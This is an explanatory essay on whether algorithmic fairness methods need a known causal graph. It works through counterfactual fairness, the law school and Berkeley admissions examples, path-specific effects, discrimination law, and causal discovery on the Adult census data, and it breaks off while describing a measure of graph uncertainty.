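# Whether fairness methods can do without a known causal graph

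## What causal graphs are, and what it would mean to do without them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether machine learning models used in decisions about loans, jobs, bail or medical care disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or age. Researchers call such a trait a sensitive attribute and write it A. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the field's methods into two kinds. Statistical methods compare groups, for example by the share of men and of women whom a model approves. Causal methods treat a causal effect of the sensitive attribute on the decision as discrimination. Most of them need a causal graph, a diagram of the variables in the problem with arrows from causes to effects.

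In applied work, people seldom know the full causal graph. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that need only part of it, or none. They do not yet know whether these methods can replace those that need the full graph, especially when a model is used on data unlike its training data.

### Graphs and equations

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Following the arrows never leads back to the start, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its descendants are all the variables reached by following arrows forward from it, and its ancestors are all those reached by following arrows backward. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and often a stronger one than drawing it. For example, leaving out the arrow from race to accident risk means assuming that race has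 no direct effect on that risk.

Two variables can move together without either causing the other. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer whose customers differ in how aggressively they drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, so red cars have more accidents. Repainting a red car would not prevent accidents, because its colour does not cause them. Aggressiveness is a confounder, a common cause that produces an association between its effects. A mediator lies on a path from a cause to its effect. In a lending example from the same paper, the sensitive attribute affects whether a person finds work, because some employers are prejudiced, and employment affects whether the person defaults on a loan. Employment therefore mediates the effect of the attribute on default. A causal graph cannot settle whether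 a lender may rely on such a mediator, because that is a moral and legal judgement.

The insurance example also shows why deleting A from the data is not enough. Suppose that drivers of a certain race buy more red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, the taste for red cars is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness, and accident risk depends on U alone. An insurer who prices on X alone overcharges drivers of that race, but one who also uses A can calculate U = X − A and price on aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, ordinary regression on X and A does this without further adjustment.

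A graph records only which variables affect which. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is an observed variable and Uᵢ is its noise term, which stands for every unmeasured influence on Vᵢ. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so a hidden confounder of two observed variables violates the model. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, which is how the model represents acting on the world rather than observing it.

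### A counterfactual in three steps

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, work through a small case inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A model estimates the probability that a person has committed fraud from the person's income I, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and the assumed equation for income is

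I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

where U is noise from a bell curve. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the model puts his probability of fraud at 0.2. What would his income have been if he had been an immigrant?

The first step, abduction, recovers Bob's noise from the facts about him, giving U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. This is the part of his income that the equation does not attribute to nationality or the common baseline, and it stays fixed in the next two steps. The second step, action, sets N to 0. The third, prediction, reruns the equation with the same noise and the new nationality, and gives I = 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

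An auditor can now run the fraud model with 0.7, the income Bob would have had as an immigrant. If the score stays at 0.2, the model passes the test for Bob. If it rises, the lower income caused the increase. A test that switched only the nationality field and left his income at 0.9 would miss this effect, and any model that doesn't take nationality as an input would pass that test automatically.

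The answer depends heavily on the equation, more than on the graph. Suppose that the noise is symmetric around zero, and replace the equation with I = 0.5 + 0.2N + (2N − 1)U. Locals now earn 0.7 + U and immigrants 0.5 − U. Each group's incomes have exactly the same distribution as before, and would also have it in any experiment that assigned nationality at random. The graph is unchanged too. Yet Bob's income as an immigrant is now 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 instead of 0.7, and no amount of data on N and I could show which is correct. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution.

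It is also unclear what "if he had been an immigrant" means. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a Black defendant whom a court assesses for the risk of reoffending. His White counterpart might be the same man born to White parents, or a man whose parents were born to White parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood. The paper leaves the question open. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be feasible alone, though not all together. Experiments that randomize the names on job applications, for instance, change only how employers perceive an applicant's race.

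### Four fairness criteria

Write X for a person's other features, Y for the outcome, Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that the person would have received if A had been a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, and for every prediction y and other value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

This means that the prediction would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. The definition uses probabilities because the facts about a person do not always determine the noise exactly, although they did for Bob.

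The other three criteria compare groups and involve no counterfactuals. For two groups, 0 and 1, they are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1. Both groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = p) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = p) for every prediction p. Among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in both groups.

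Anyone with a table of predictions, outcomes and group labels can check these three criteria, but they rarely hold together. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 positive outcomes in the first and 20 in the second, and a model correctly flags 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 20% of the negatives in each group. Equalized odds holds because these rates are the same in both groups. But the model flags 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second, so demographic parity fails. Calibration also fails, because 80% of the people flagged in the first group turn out positive, compared with 50% in the second. Anthis and Veitch note that the exceptions are unusual cases, such as a perfectly accurate model or groups with equal outcome rates.

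Counterfactual fairness, unlike all three, applies to individuals. Kusner and colleagues object to any criterion that constrains only an average effect, because a model could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

They also give a simple sufficient condition for their own criterion. Changing A alters only A and its descendants, so a prediction that uses only non-descendants of A cannot change. Applying this rule to observed variables requires knowing which ones are descendants of A, but it doesn't require any equations. In many problems, though, few or no observed variables are non-descendants. A full structural model helps because its noise terms are also non-descendants, so a fraud model could use Bob's noise term of 0.2 in place of his 0.9.

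### Kinds of distribution shift

A model that satisfies one of these criteria on its training data may violate it after a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data in use. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) classify shifts by the part of the causal graph that changes. They add a node S for the environment, such as the hospital, and draw an arrow from S to every variable whose distribution, given its parents, differs between environments.

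An arrow from S to A represents a demographic shift, in which P(A) changes, as when the second hospital has older patients. An arrow from S to X represents a covariate shift, in which P(X | parents of X) changes, as when the second hospital uses different cameras. An arrow from S to Y represents a label shift, in which P(Y | parents of Y) changes, as when a disease is more common at the second hospital or doctors there assign the diagnosis differently. A shift with more than one of these arrows is compound. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device. It produces different pictures, and it may also reach some demographic groups before others and, within those groups, healthier patients before sicker ones or the reverse.

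Many authors use the same words more narrowly. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), standard label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed, and demographic shift means that P(A) changes while P(X, Y | A) stays fixed. These narrow definitions make the mathematics manageable, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that covariate shift alone or label shift alone is not enough for common tasks. Still, according to the same paper, nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in the new data without some assumption about the shift.

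The kind of shift determines whether a fairness gap stays the same. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, doesn't change if the distribution of the model's inputs within each group stays the same. The equalized odds gap doesn't change if the distribution of inputs stays the same among people with the same group and outcome. A demographic shift in the narrow sense therefore changes neither gap, but a change of cameras may widen either one.

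### From a full model to no graph

Fairness methods differ in how much their users must assert about causes. The most demanding methods require a full structural model, with both graph and equations, which lets them compute individual counterfactuals such as Bob's 0.7. A partial graph, in which some lines have no arrowhead, can be enough to identify some non-descendants of A. Other methods use a learned graph, which a causal discovery algorithm infers from data. The algorithm can usually identify only an equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. *FairPFN* (2025) introduces a pre-trained model, a network trained on synthetic data sets from many artificial structural causal models, which the user applies to real data without supplying a graph. Group statistics require only predictions and group labels, plus outcomes for equalized odds and calibration.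 Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its worst loss over a set of possible data distributions, and the user only has to choose that set.

A method is graph-free if its user supplies no causal graph, but it may still depend on many other assumptions. The discovery algorithm that Valério and colleagues use is reliable only if the data include every common cause of the measured variables and were not selectively sampled, as court records are when they contain only people the police chose to arrest. Zuo and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden confounders or selection bias. The synthetic models behind *FairPFN* are small neural networks with Gaussian noise, so its corrections can be trusted only to the extent that real data resemble what such networks produce. DRO guarantees protection only against the distributions in the chosen set.

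Even group statistics can raise causal questions, because equalized odds and calibration take the recorded outcome at face value. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Equal error rates in predicting arrests would leave that disparity in place. Noticing the problem requires asking what led to the arrests, which is a causal question even if nobody draws a graph.

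### Three senses of "replace"

Whether a graph-free method can replace a causal one depends on what the causal one was for. If it was meant to produce predictions that meet a particular criterion, usually counterfactual fairness, the replacement must meet that same criterion, not a similar one that is easier to measure. Anthis and Veitch prove that under certain causal structures, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one of the group criteria. Checking group rates would then be enough, but recognizing such a structure requires causal knowledge.

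A hospital about to install a model bought elsewhere, by contrast, needs the gaps between groups to stay small among its own patients. For this purpose, a replacement for a causal method succeeds if the gaps after the shift are no larger than the causal method would have left. Anyone with labelled data from the new setting can measure the gaps, and using a causal graph does not make up for wider ones.

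The last use of a causal graph is to explain a disparity. Suppose the tax authority finds that its model flags immigrants more often than locals. The model may use nationality directly, in which case the remedy is to remove that input. It may use income, which nationality affects, and then the authority has to decide whether income is a legitimate ground for suspicion. Or past inspectors may have audited immigrants more often, so that the records contain more of their fraud, and the authority needs better records. All three causes can produce the same gap. Kusner and colleagues argue on these grounds that criteria built purely on probabilistic independence "are unable to address how unfairness is occurring".

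A method can succeed in some of these senses and fail in another. For example, a model that gives everyone the same prediction needs no causal graph. It is counterfactually fair, and it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds under any distribution shift. But it doesn't explain the disparities in the data and is useless as a predictor, so a comparison of fairness methods has to report accuracy as well as fairness gaps.

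## What a given causal graph makes possible, on two admissions data sets

An analyst who has a causal graph can build a counterfactually fair predictor, or split a gap between groups into the parts that arise through different causal paths to the decision. Group rates alone are not enough for either task. Kusner and colleagues built such a predictor with records of US law students. The usual example of splitting a gap is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973.

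### Predicting law school grades

Survey data from the Law School Admission Council cover 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. Kusner and colleagues use each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). A school might want to predict an applicant's FYA without disadvantaging anyone for their race or sex.

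The assumed graph has arrows from race and sex to GPA, LSAT and FYA, because the researchers believe that social factors bias all three. Ordinary models are not counterfactually fair under this graph. An "unaware" model takes only GPA and LSAT as inputs, but its predictions still depend on race and sex through those scores. A "full" model also takes race and sex as inputs. In the car insurance example, regression on both car colour and race was enough, because race had no effect on accident risk. Here race and sex affect FYA itself, so the full model learns those effects and reproduces them in its predictions.

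The least demanding remedy is to use only non-descendants of A. To prove that this works, let W be a set of variables that contains neither A nor any descendant of A, and let the prediction be Ŷ = g(W). We find what W would have been for a given person by keeping the person's noise terms, setting A to another value a′ and rerunning the equations. No variable in W has A or a descendant of A as a parent, since that would make it a descendant of A too. The equations for W therefore have the same inputs as before and give the same values, so g(W) is also unchanged. If the facts about the person leave the noise uncertain, the argument holds for each possible value of the noise, so the distribution of Ŷ is unchanged too.

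Oddly, this remedy permits the use of a mother's race, because it is a cause of her child's race and so not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who lists race as sensitive should list its causes too. The remedy has a worse problem in the law school data, where GPA and LSAT are both descendants of race and sex. No inputs remain, so every applicant would get the same prediction.

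To recover some information, the researchers add an unmeasured variable, a student's knowledge K, with arrows to all three scores. Writing R for race and S for sex, they assume:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(w₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

They fit the coefficients to the training data. For each student, they then draw many values of K from its distribution given that student's scores, race and sex. They use these draws to train a predictor of FYA that takes K as its only input. For a new applicant, they average the predictor's output over such draws.

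The crucial assumption here is that neither race nor sex affects K, so the graph has no arrow from either one to K. Suppose poor schools had taught students of one race less. The fitted model would attribute the resulting difference in average scores to the arrows from race to the scores, and the average K would still be the same for every race. K is therefore closer to a student's standing relative to others of the same race and sex than to knowledge in the everyday sense.

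The last approach drops K and gives each score an additive error:

GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + ε₁

with a similar equation for LSAT. An analyst regresses GPA on race and sex and keeps the residual, which is the difference between a student's actual and predicted GPA. If the regression predicts 3.1 for people of an applicant's race and sex, and the applicant has 3.4, the residual is 0.3. The two residuals, for GPA and LSAT, then serve as the inputs for predicting FYA. The errors must be independent of race and sex, but they may be correlated with each other, so the analyst need not explain why students with good grades also do well on the exam. In exchange, the equation requires that race shift the GPA of everyone in a group by the same amount. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a slightly stronger assumption than the one about K, because it makes each score an exact function of race, sex and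 one error term.

They trained all the models on 80% of the data and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of predicted FYA on the rest:

| Model | Inputs to the final predictor | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Residuals | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge | K | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are about 5% and 6% higher than the full model's. The paper gives no error for a constant prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of the useful information the fair models keep, even though these increases look small.

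The researchers also checked how unfair the two ordinary models were. They assumed the model with K was correct, used it to generate scores for the students with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions in every comparison, and the unaware model's predictions somewhat less. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, because the fitted effects of sex on GPA and LSAT were weak. The test isn't evidence for the model's equations, because it assumes they are correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that researchers ordinarily evaluate causal methods by assuming the right model and checking how the algorithm performs. The data set has since been widely used, including to test pre-trained models that need no graph and in a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness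 differs from demographic parity.

### The reversal at Berkeley

In the autumn of 1973, Berkeley's graduate division decided on 12,763 applications to 101 departments. It admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. The gap is wider in the six largest departments, which R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* puts at 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%). Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for each of the six:

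| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four departments, and men led by only three or four percentage points in the other two. The overall gap arises because women and men applied to different departments. About half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most applicants, compared with 7% of the women. Statisticians call such a reversal between subgroup and overall rates Simpson's paradox. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell, who first analysed the Berkeley data in 1975, concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination against women.

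Choosing whether to compare overall or departmental admission rates requires a causal graph as well as arithmetic. The usual graph has an arrow from sex to department, another from department to admission, and possibly a direct arrow from sex to admission. Department is then a mediator, so comparing overall rates measures the total effect of sex on admission, while comparing rates within departments isolates the direct effect.

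The natural direct effect expresses this in a single number. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, describes it with an imagined experiment in which female applicants keep their choice of department but write "male" on the form. If no hidden variable affects both the choice of department and admission, one can calculate the effect from the table:

Direct effect = Σ over departments d of P(d | woman) × [P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)]

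For the natural indirect effect, by contrast, women keep the admission rates of women but spread their applications as men did. The results for the four possible combinations are as follows.

| | Women's choice of departments | Men's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Women's admission rates | 30.4% | 51.5% |
| Men's admission rates | 30.3% | 44.5% |

For women, the direct effect of being treated as men is almost zero, and the indirect effect of choosing departments as men did is about 21 points. The two do not add up to the total gap of 14 points, because the effect of each change depends on whether the other has been made. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at women's rates, their overall admission rate would have been 7 points higher. Freedman and colleagues apply both sets of rates to the combined pool of applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women.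 The direct effect therefore ranges from zero to 7 points in women's favour, depending on whose choices serve as the weights. The 51.5% is also the least reliable figure in the table, because it applies a rate observed for 108 women in department A to 825 men.

The average of zero combines departments whose differences cancel out. Department A favoured women by 20 points but received few applications from them, while C and E slightly favoured men and received more than half of the women's applications. Bhadane and colleagues warn of such cancellation and therefore prefer to require that sex make no difference in any department. The six departments do worse by that standard, because the difference in department A is about four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

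### Choosing the unfair paths

If department choice is an acceptable reason for a difference in admission and sex as such is not, a fairness criterion should forbid the direct path and allow the other. Path-specific fairness does this. An analyst first chooses a set π of unfair paths from A to the decision. The path-specific effect, as Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, write it, is

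P(Y = 1 if A were a′ along π and a along all other paths) − P(Y = 1 if A were a)

and fairness requires it to be zero. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed a criterion of this kind in 2018, and Silvia Chiappa followed in 2019 with a counterfactual version. Kusner and colleagues have a related definition in the supplement to their paper: change a person's A, hold the features that lie on no unfair path at their actual values, and require that the prediction stay the same. When π contains only the direct arrow from sex to admission, the path-specific effect is the natural direct effect.

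Whether the Berkeley admissions count as unfair depends on which paths the criterion rules out. Ordinary counterfactual fairness rules out every path from sex to admission, and Bhadane and colleagues prove that on the Berkeley graph it implies demographic parity. The 14-point gap therefore violates it, even if every department treated men and women identically. The path-specific criterion permits a gap that comes from department choice. Kusner and colleagues justify this by interpreting the arrow from sex to department as the applicant's free choice. Someone who thinks the departments that were easier to get into were unwelcoming to women would add the path through department to π and reach the opposite conclusion from the same graph and data.

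Drawing every arrow is laborious when there are dozens of variables, so *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proposes a coarser template, the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators W, which A may affect, and the confounders Z, which A does not affect but which may share hidden causes with A. Arrows may run from A and Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. The user doesn't need to know how the variables within W or within Z affect one another, so the template represents a family of graphs.

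For Berkeley, W contains only the department, and Z is empty. Plečko and Bareinboim's other example is COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. They put age and sex in Z, and the charge and the records of juvenile and earlier offences in W. The tool classified non-White defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White ones. An analyst can use the template to ask how much of this gap is a direct effect of race, how much runs through criminal records, and how much comes from differences in age and sex that race did not cause.

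The standard fairness model requires less causal knowledge than a full graph, but it also gives less detail. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer whose hiring depends on candidates' political beliefs, partly through their home address and partly through their record of community service. They accept the path through community service but not the one through address. The model puts both variables in W and yields one indirect effect for the pair. Separating the two effects requires some of the arrows that the model leaves out. The model also excludes hidden common causes between most of its groups of variables, and an analyst who sorts a variable into the wrong group will get a wrong answer.

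A group gap alone cannot replace even this much causal knowledge. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a toy version of Berkeley that has two kinds of department. The probability of choosing the sciences is λ higher for men than for women, applying to the sciences raises the chance of admission by β, and being male raises it directly by α. The gap in admission is therefore α + λβ. It is 14 points both when α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, where department choice accounts for all of it, and when α = 0.14 and λ = 0, where department choice accounts for none of it.

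### Testing for a direct effect

The Berkeley calculations required no structural equations, but they did assume that department choice and admission had no hidden common cause. William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. He showed with an example that comparing admission rates within departments could mislead if, say, an applicant's state of residence affected both.

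Technical preparation is another candidate. Suppose a fair committee would admit 80% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the rest, regardless of sex. The field's reputation may discourage women from applying unless they are very well prepared, so suppose also that 90% of female applicants but only 50% of male applicants are well prepared. The fair committee would admit 74% of the women and 50% of the men. If the data showed 50% for both, the equal rates would be a sign of discrimination against women.

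Bhadane and colleagues ask what the data can establish with and without Kruskal's hidden variable. Without it, if sex has no direct effect on admission, the two are independent within each department, which a standard test can check. If the test rejects independence, there is a direct effect, whatever the equations are, but a failure to reject does not prove fairness. For example, a committee could toss a coin for each applicant and admit women on heads and men on tails. Both sexes would have an admission rate of 50%, yet every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been of the other sex.

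With a hidden common cause, sex and admission need not be independent within a department even if the committee ignores sex, so that test no longer works. A weaker one survives. If sex has no direct effect, then whether department d would admit a given applicant does not depend on the applicant's sex. Nobody can then be both a person who would apply to d and get in as a man and a person who would apply to d and fail as a woman. The shares of these two kinds of people cannot exceed 100% together:

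P(D = d, Y = 1 | man) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | woman) ≤ 1

The same holds with men and women exchanged. The argument assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission, so the observed shares among men match those we would see if the whole population were men. Pearl derived these conditions, the instrumental-variable inequalities, in 1995. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, for data of this form, these inequalities are the only constraints the hypothesis implies, so no other test on the same three variables could do better.

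They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the distribution that the Berkeley data support, and none violated the inequalities. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data. That is correct, but the test could hardly have given any other result. In department C, the sum is 4.5% for men who applied and got in plus 21.3% for women who applied and did not, or about 26%. If C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would still have been only 44%, and the other five departments could not have exceeded 37%. Applicants were spread so widely across departments that no pattern of admissions, however biased, would have violated the inequalities. The inequalities can reveal a direct effect only where a single department attracts a large share of both sexes.

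Bhadane and colleagues give a formula for the range of direct effects that sex could have on admission in one department if a hidden common cause is possible. For department C, the observed difference is 3 points in favour of men, but the formula allows any effect of being a woman from −81 to +74 points. Assuming that no such cause exists narrows this range to a single number, but the Berkeley data cannot confirm that assumption.

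The same researchers tried their tests on 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. This gap, unlike Berkeley's, persists within academic fields. The data show unfairness if no hidden factor affects both the field and the award; otherwise, the answer is again undecidable.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

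Two doctrines in US discrimination law resemble the division into direct and indirect effects. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A plaintiff can try to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have been treated better. Disparate impact means that a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group, and an employer can defend the practice by showing that the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct effect. They assess disparate impact by the disparity that remains after excluding any part that runs through variables that business necessity permits.

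In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) point out that a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment must show a causal connection between the trait and the decision, which a difference in rates does not establish. But a causal graph cannot determine which mediators the law accepts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs, and fewer Black than White candidates had one. The graph, from race to diploma to job, has the same shape as Berkeley's path through department choice. The US Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the business did not need the requirement.

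For longer paths, Binkyte and colleagues consider the effect along the whole path acceptable if at least one mediator on it is a legitimate explanation. This rule seems too generous. Suppose an employer values community service, and candidates from some neighbourhoods have few chances to do any. Under the rule, a disparity that starts with where people live would be acceptable, even though Binkyte and colleagues consider residence an illegitimate ground when an employer uses it openly.

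The fair predictors for law schools are also hard to reconcile with the doctrine of disparate treatment. Both need the applicant's race and sex, one to infer K and the other to calculate the residuals, so two applicants with the same GPA and LSAT can receive different predictions because of their race. Kusner and colleagues count this as fair because the correction removes an effect of race on the scores. Plečko and Bareinboim describe disparate treatment as a doctrine that prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision process, and on that description the correction itself is suspect.

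A deeper objection concerns the phrase "similarly situated". The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously* (2023) recounts the philosopher Lily Hu's criticism of measuring discrimination as a direct effect. The example is a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names that suggested different races. Hu considers it incoherent to imagine changing a person's race while keeping all their qualifications and other attributes the same, because race shapes those attributes. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), path-specific methods do better here because they can also count effects of race that run through family income and work history, but both approaches still define discrimination by comparing how a decision-maker treats a person and that person's counterfactual counterpart.

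A graph whose variables describe individual applicants cannot represent some kinds of discrimination. Suppose a university cut the budgets of the departments that attracted the most women. Those departments would reject more applicants, men and women at equal rates. The direct effect of sex on admission would be zero in each department, and the harm to women would appear only as a result of where they had chosen to apply.

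## Why the graph is uncertain, shown on the Adult census data

The Berkeley graph has only three observed variables, and it is still unclear whether a hidden common cause belongs in it. Most applied data sets have many more variables. One of the best known is Adult, 48,842 US census records that include each person's age, sex, race, education, occupation, working hours and marital status. Fairness researchers use it to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Several groups have tried to learn a causal graph from these records, and their graphs differ in ways that matter for fairness.

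### What the data leave open

Ten variables make 45 pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or none. Valério and colleagues put the number of possible graphs without loops at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Experts can consider the pairs one by one, but even an expert who judged each pair correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 45 right only about one time in ten.

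Data cannot always settle the question either. Suppose that education and income are independent among people in the same occupation. Education could affect occupation, which affects income. Income could instead affect occupation, which affects education, or occupation could affect both. All three graphs imply the same independence, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them. A discovery algorithm therefore draws lines without arrowheads between education and occupation and between occupation and income.

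This ambiguity matters most when one end of the chain is the sensitive attribute. If sex replaces education, occupation is a descendant of sex in the first graph but not in the other two, so whether a counterfactually fair model may use occupation as an input depends on which graph is correct. Common knowledge resolves this case, because a person's occupation does not determine their sex at birth. It helps less with pairs such as marital status and working hours, where either could plausibly affect the other.

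Hidden common causes add to the uncertainty. The Adult records do not include inherited wealth, for example, which may affect both education and income. An algorithm that assumes there are no hidden variables would tend to attribute the whole association between education and income to an effect of one on the other.

### Who is in the data, and what changing sex or race means

The law school graph in the previous section has no arrows into race or sex, and its noise terms are independent. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that these two assumptions together imply a third, called ignorability:

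X(a) is independent of A, for every value a

X(a) stands for the features a person would have had if A had been a. For law school applicants, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have looked just like those of the women who applied. A randomized trial guarantees ignorability because chance alone decides who receives the treatment.

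Sex at birth is also close to random, so the assumption is fairly reasonable for a whole population. It is much less reasonable for law school applicants, because some of the men who applied might have been discouraged from a legal career if they had been born female. In the 1950s, most of them might never have gone to college. Fawkes and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the sensitive attribute is a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who applies to law school with that disability is probably exceptional. But under the standard model, their counterfactual self is an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair by this model treats them as average.

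The paper also derives the exact condition under which selection does no harm. If 2% of men and 1% of women apply, then men with any given scores must have been exactly half as likely to apply had they been born female. The condition fails if discouragement affects weaker students more than stronger ones. It could hold only by coincidence, and causal discovery algorithms commonly assume that such coincidences do not occur (the faithfulness assumption). Anyone who relies on faithfulness to learn a graph from selected data therefore has reason to doubt any graph of those data with independent noise and no arrows into sex.

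Race is harder still, and the paper's formal analysis omits it. A child's race, neighbourhood and family wealth all depend on the parents, so race is not random even in the whole population. Two analysts who agree on every fact about hiring could also draw the arrow between race and name in opposite directions, depending on what they mean by "race". A person's name is partly an effect of ancestry, but it is one of the causes of the race that an employer perceives from a job application.

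### Three algorithms, one data set

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three discovery algorithms to the same Adult variables. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line when the two variables are independent given some of the others, then adds arrowheads where the independences determine their direction. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) looks for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes extra arrows. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more arrowheads undetermined.

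PC produced a dense graph, with a direct arrow from sex to income and further paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES also found the direct path from sex, but no directed path from race to income. The FCI graph had only one fully directed path to income from any of the four attributes under study (race, sex, age and marital status). That path began at marital status, and the paths from sex and race were unresolved.

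An auditor with the PC graph could therefore ask whether working hours are a legitimate reason for a difference in income between men and women. With the GES graph, the auditor might report that race has no effect on income. With the FCI graph, the auditor could not say whether sex or race has any effect. Zanna and colleagues warn that the absence of a path depends on the recorded variables and the chosen algorithm, and that the records leave out discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education. They propose that auditors publish a "causal card" with each claim, stating whether it is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved.

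They present the case as an illustration and do not argue that the three graphs are equally credible. FCI and PC do not really contradict each other about sex, since FCI makes weaker assumptions and therefore supports fewer conclusions. The difference between PC and GES is more troubling. Both assume there are no hidden common causes, and with enough data they would find the same equivalence class if their assumptions held. They produced very different graphs from almost 49,000 records, which suggests that some of the assumptions are false for Adult.

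### Measuring the uncertainty

Instead of choosing one graph, Valério and colleagues carry the uncertainty through to the fairness audit. They resample the training data many times with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, and run a discovery algorithm on each resample. The algorithm returns an equivalence class each time, and they list every graph in it. Pooling the lists gives a large collection of graphs. For each arrow e that appears in the collection, they take the share pₑ of graphs that contain it and calculate its entropy:

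Hₑ = −pₑ log pₑ − (1 − pₑ) log(1 − pₑ)

The entropy is averaged over the arrows and scaled to run from 0 to 1. An arrow found in half the graphs has the maximum entropy of 1, and one found in 90% of them has an entropy of 0.47.

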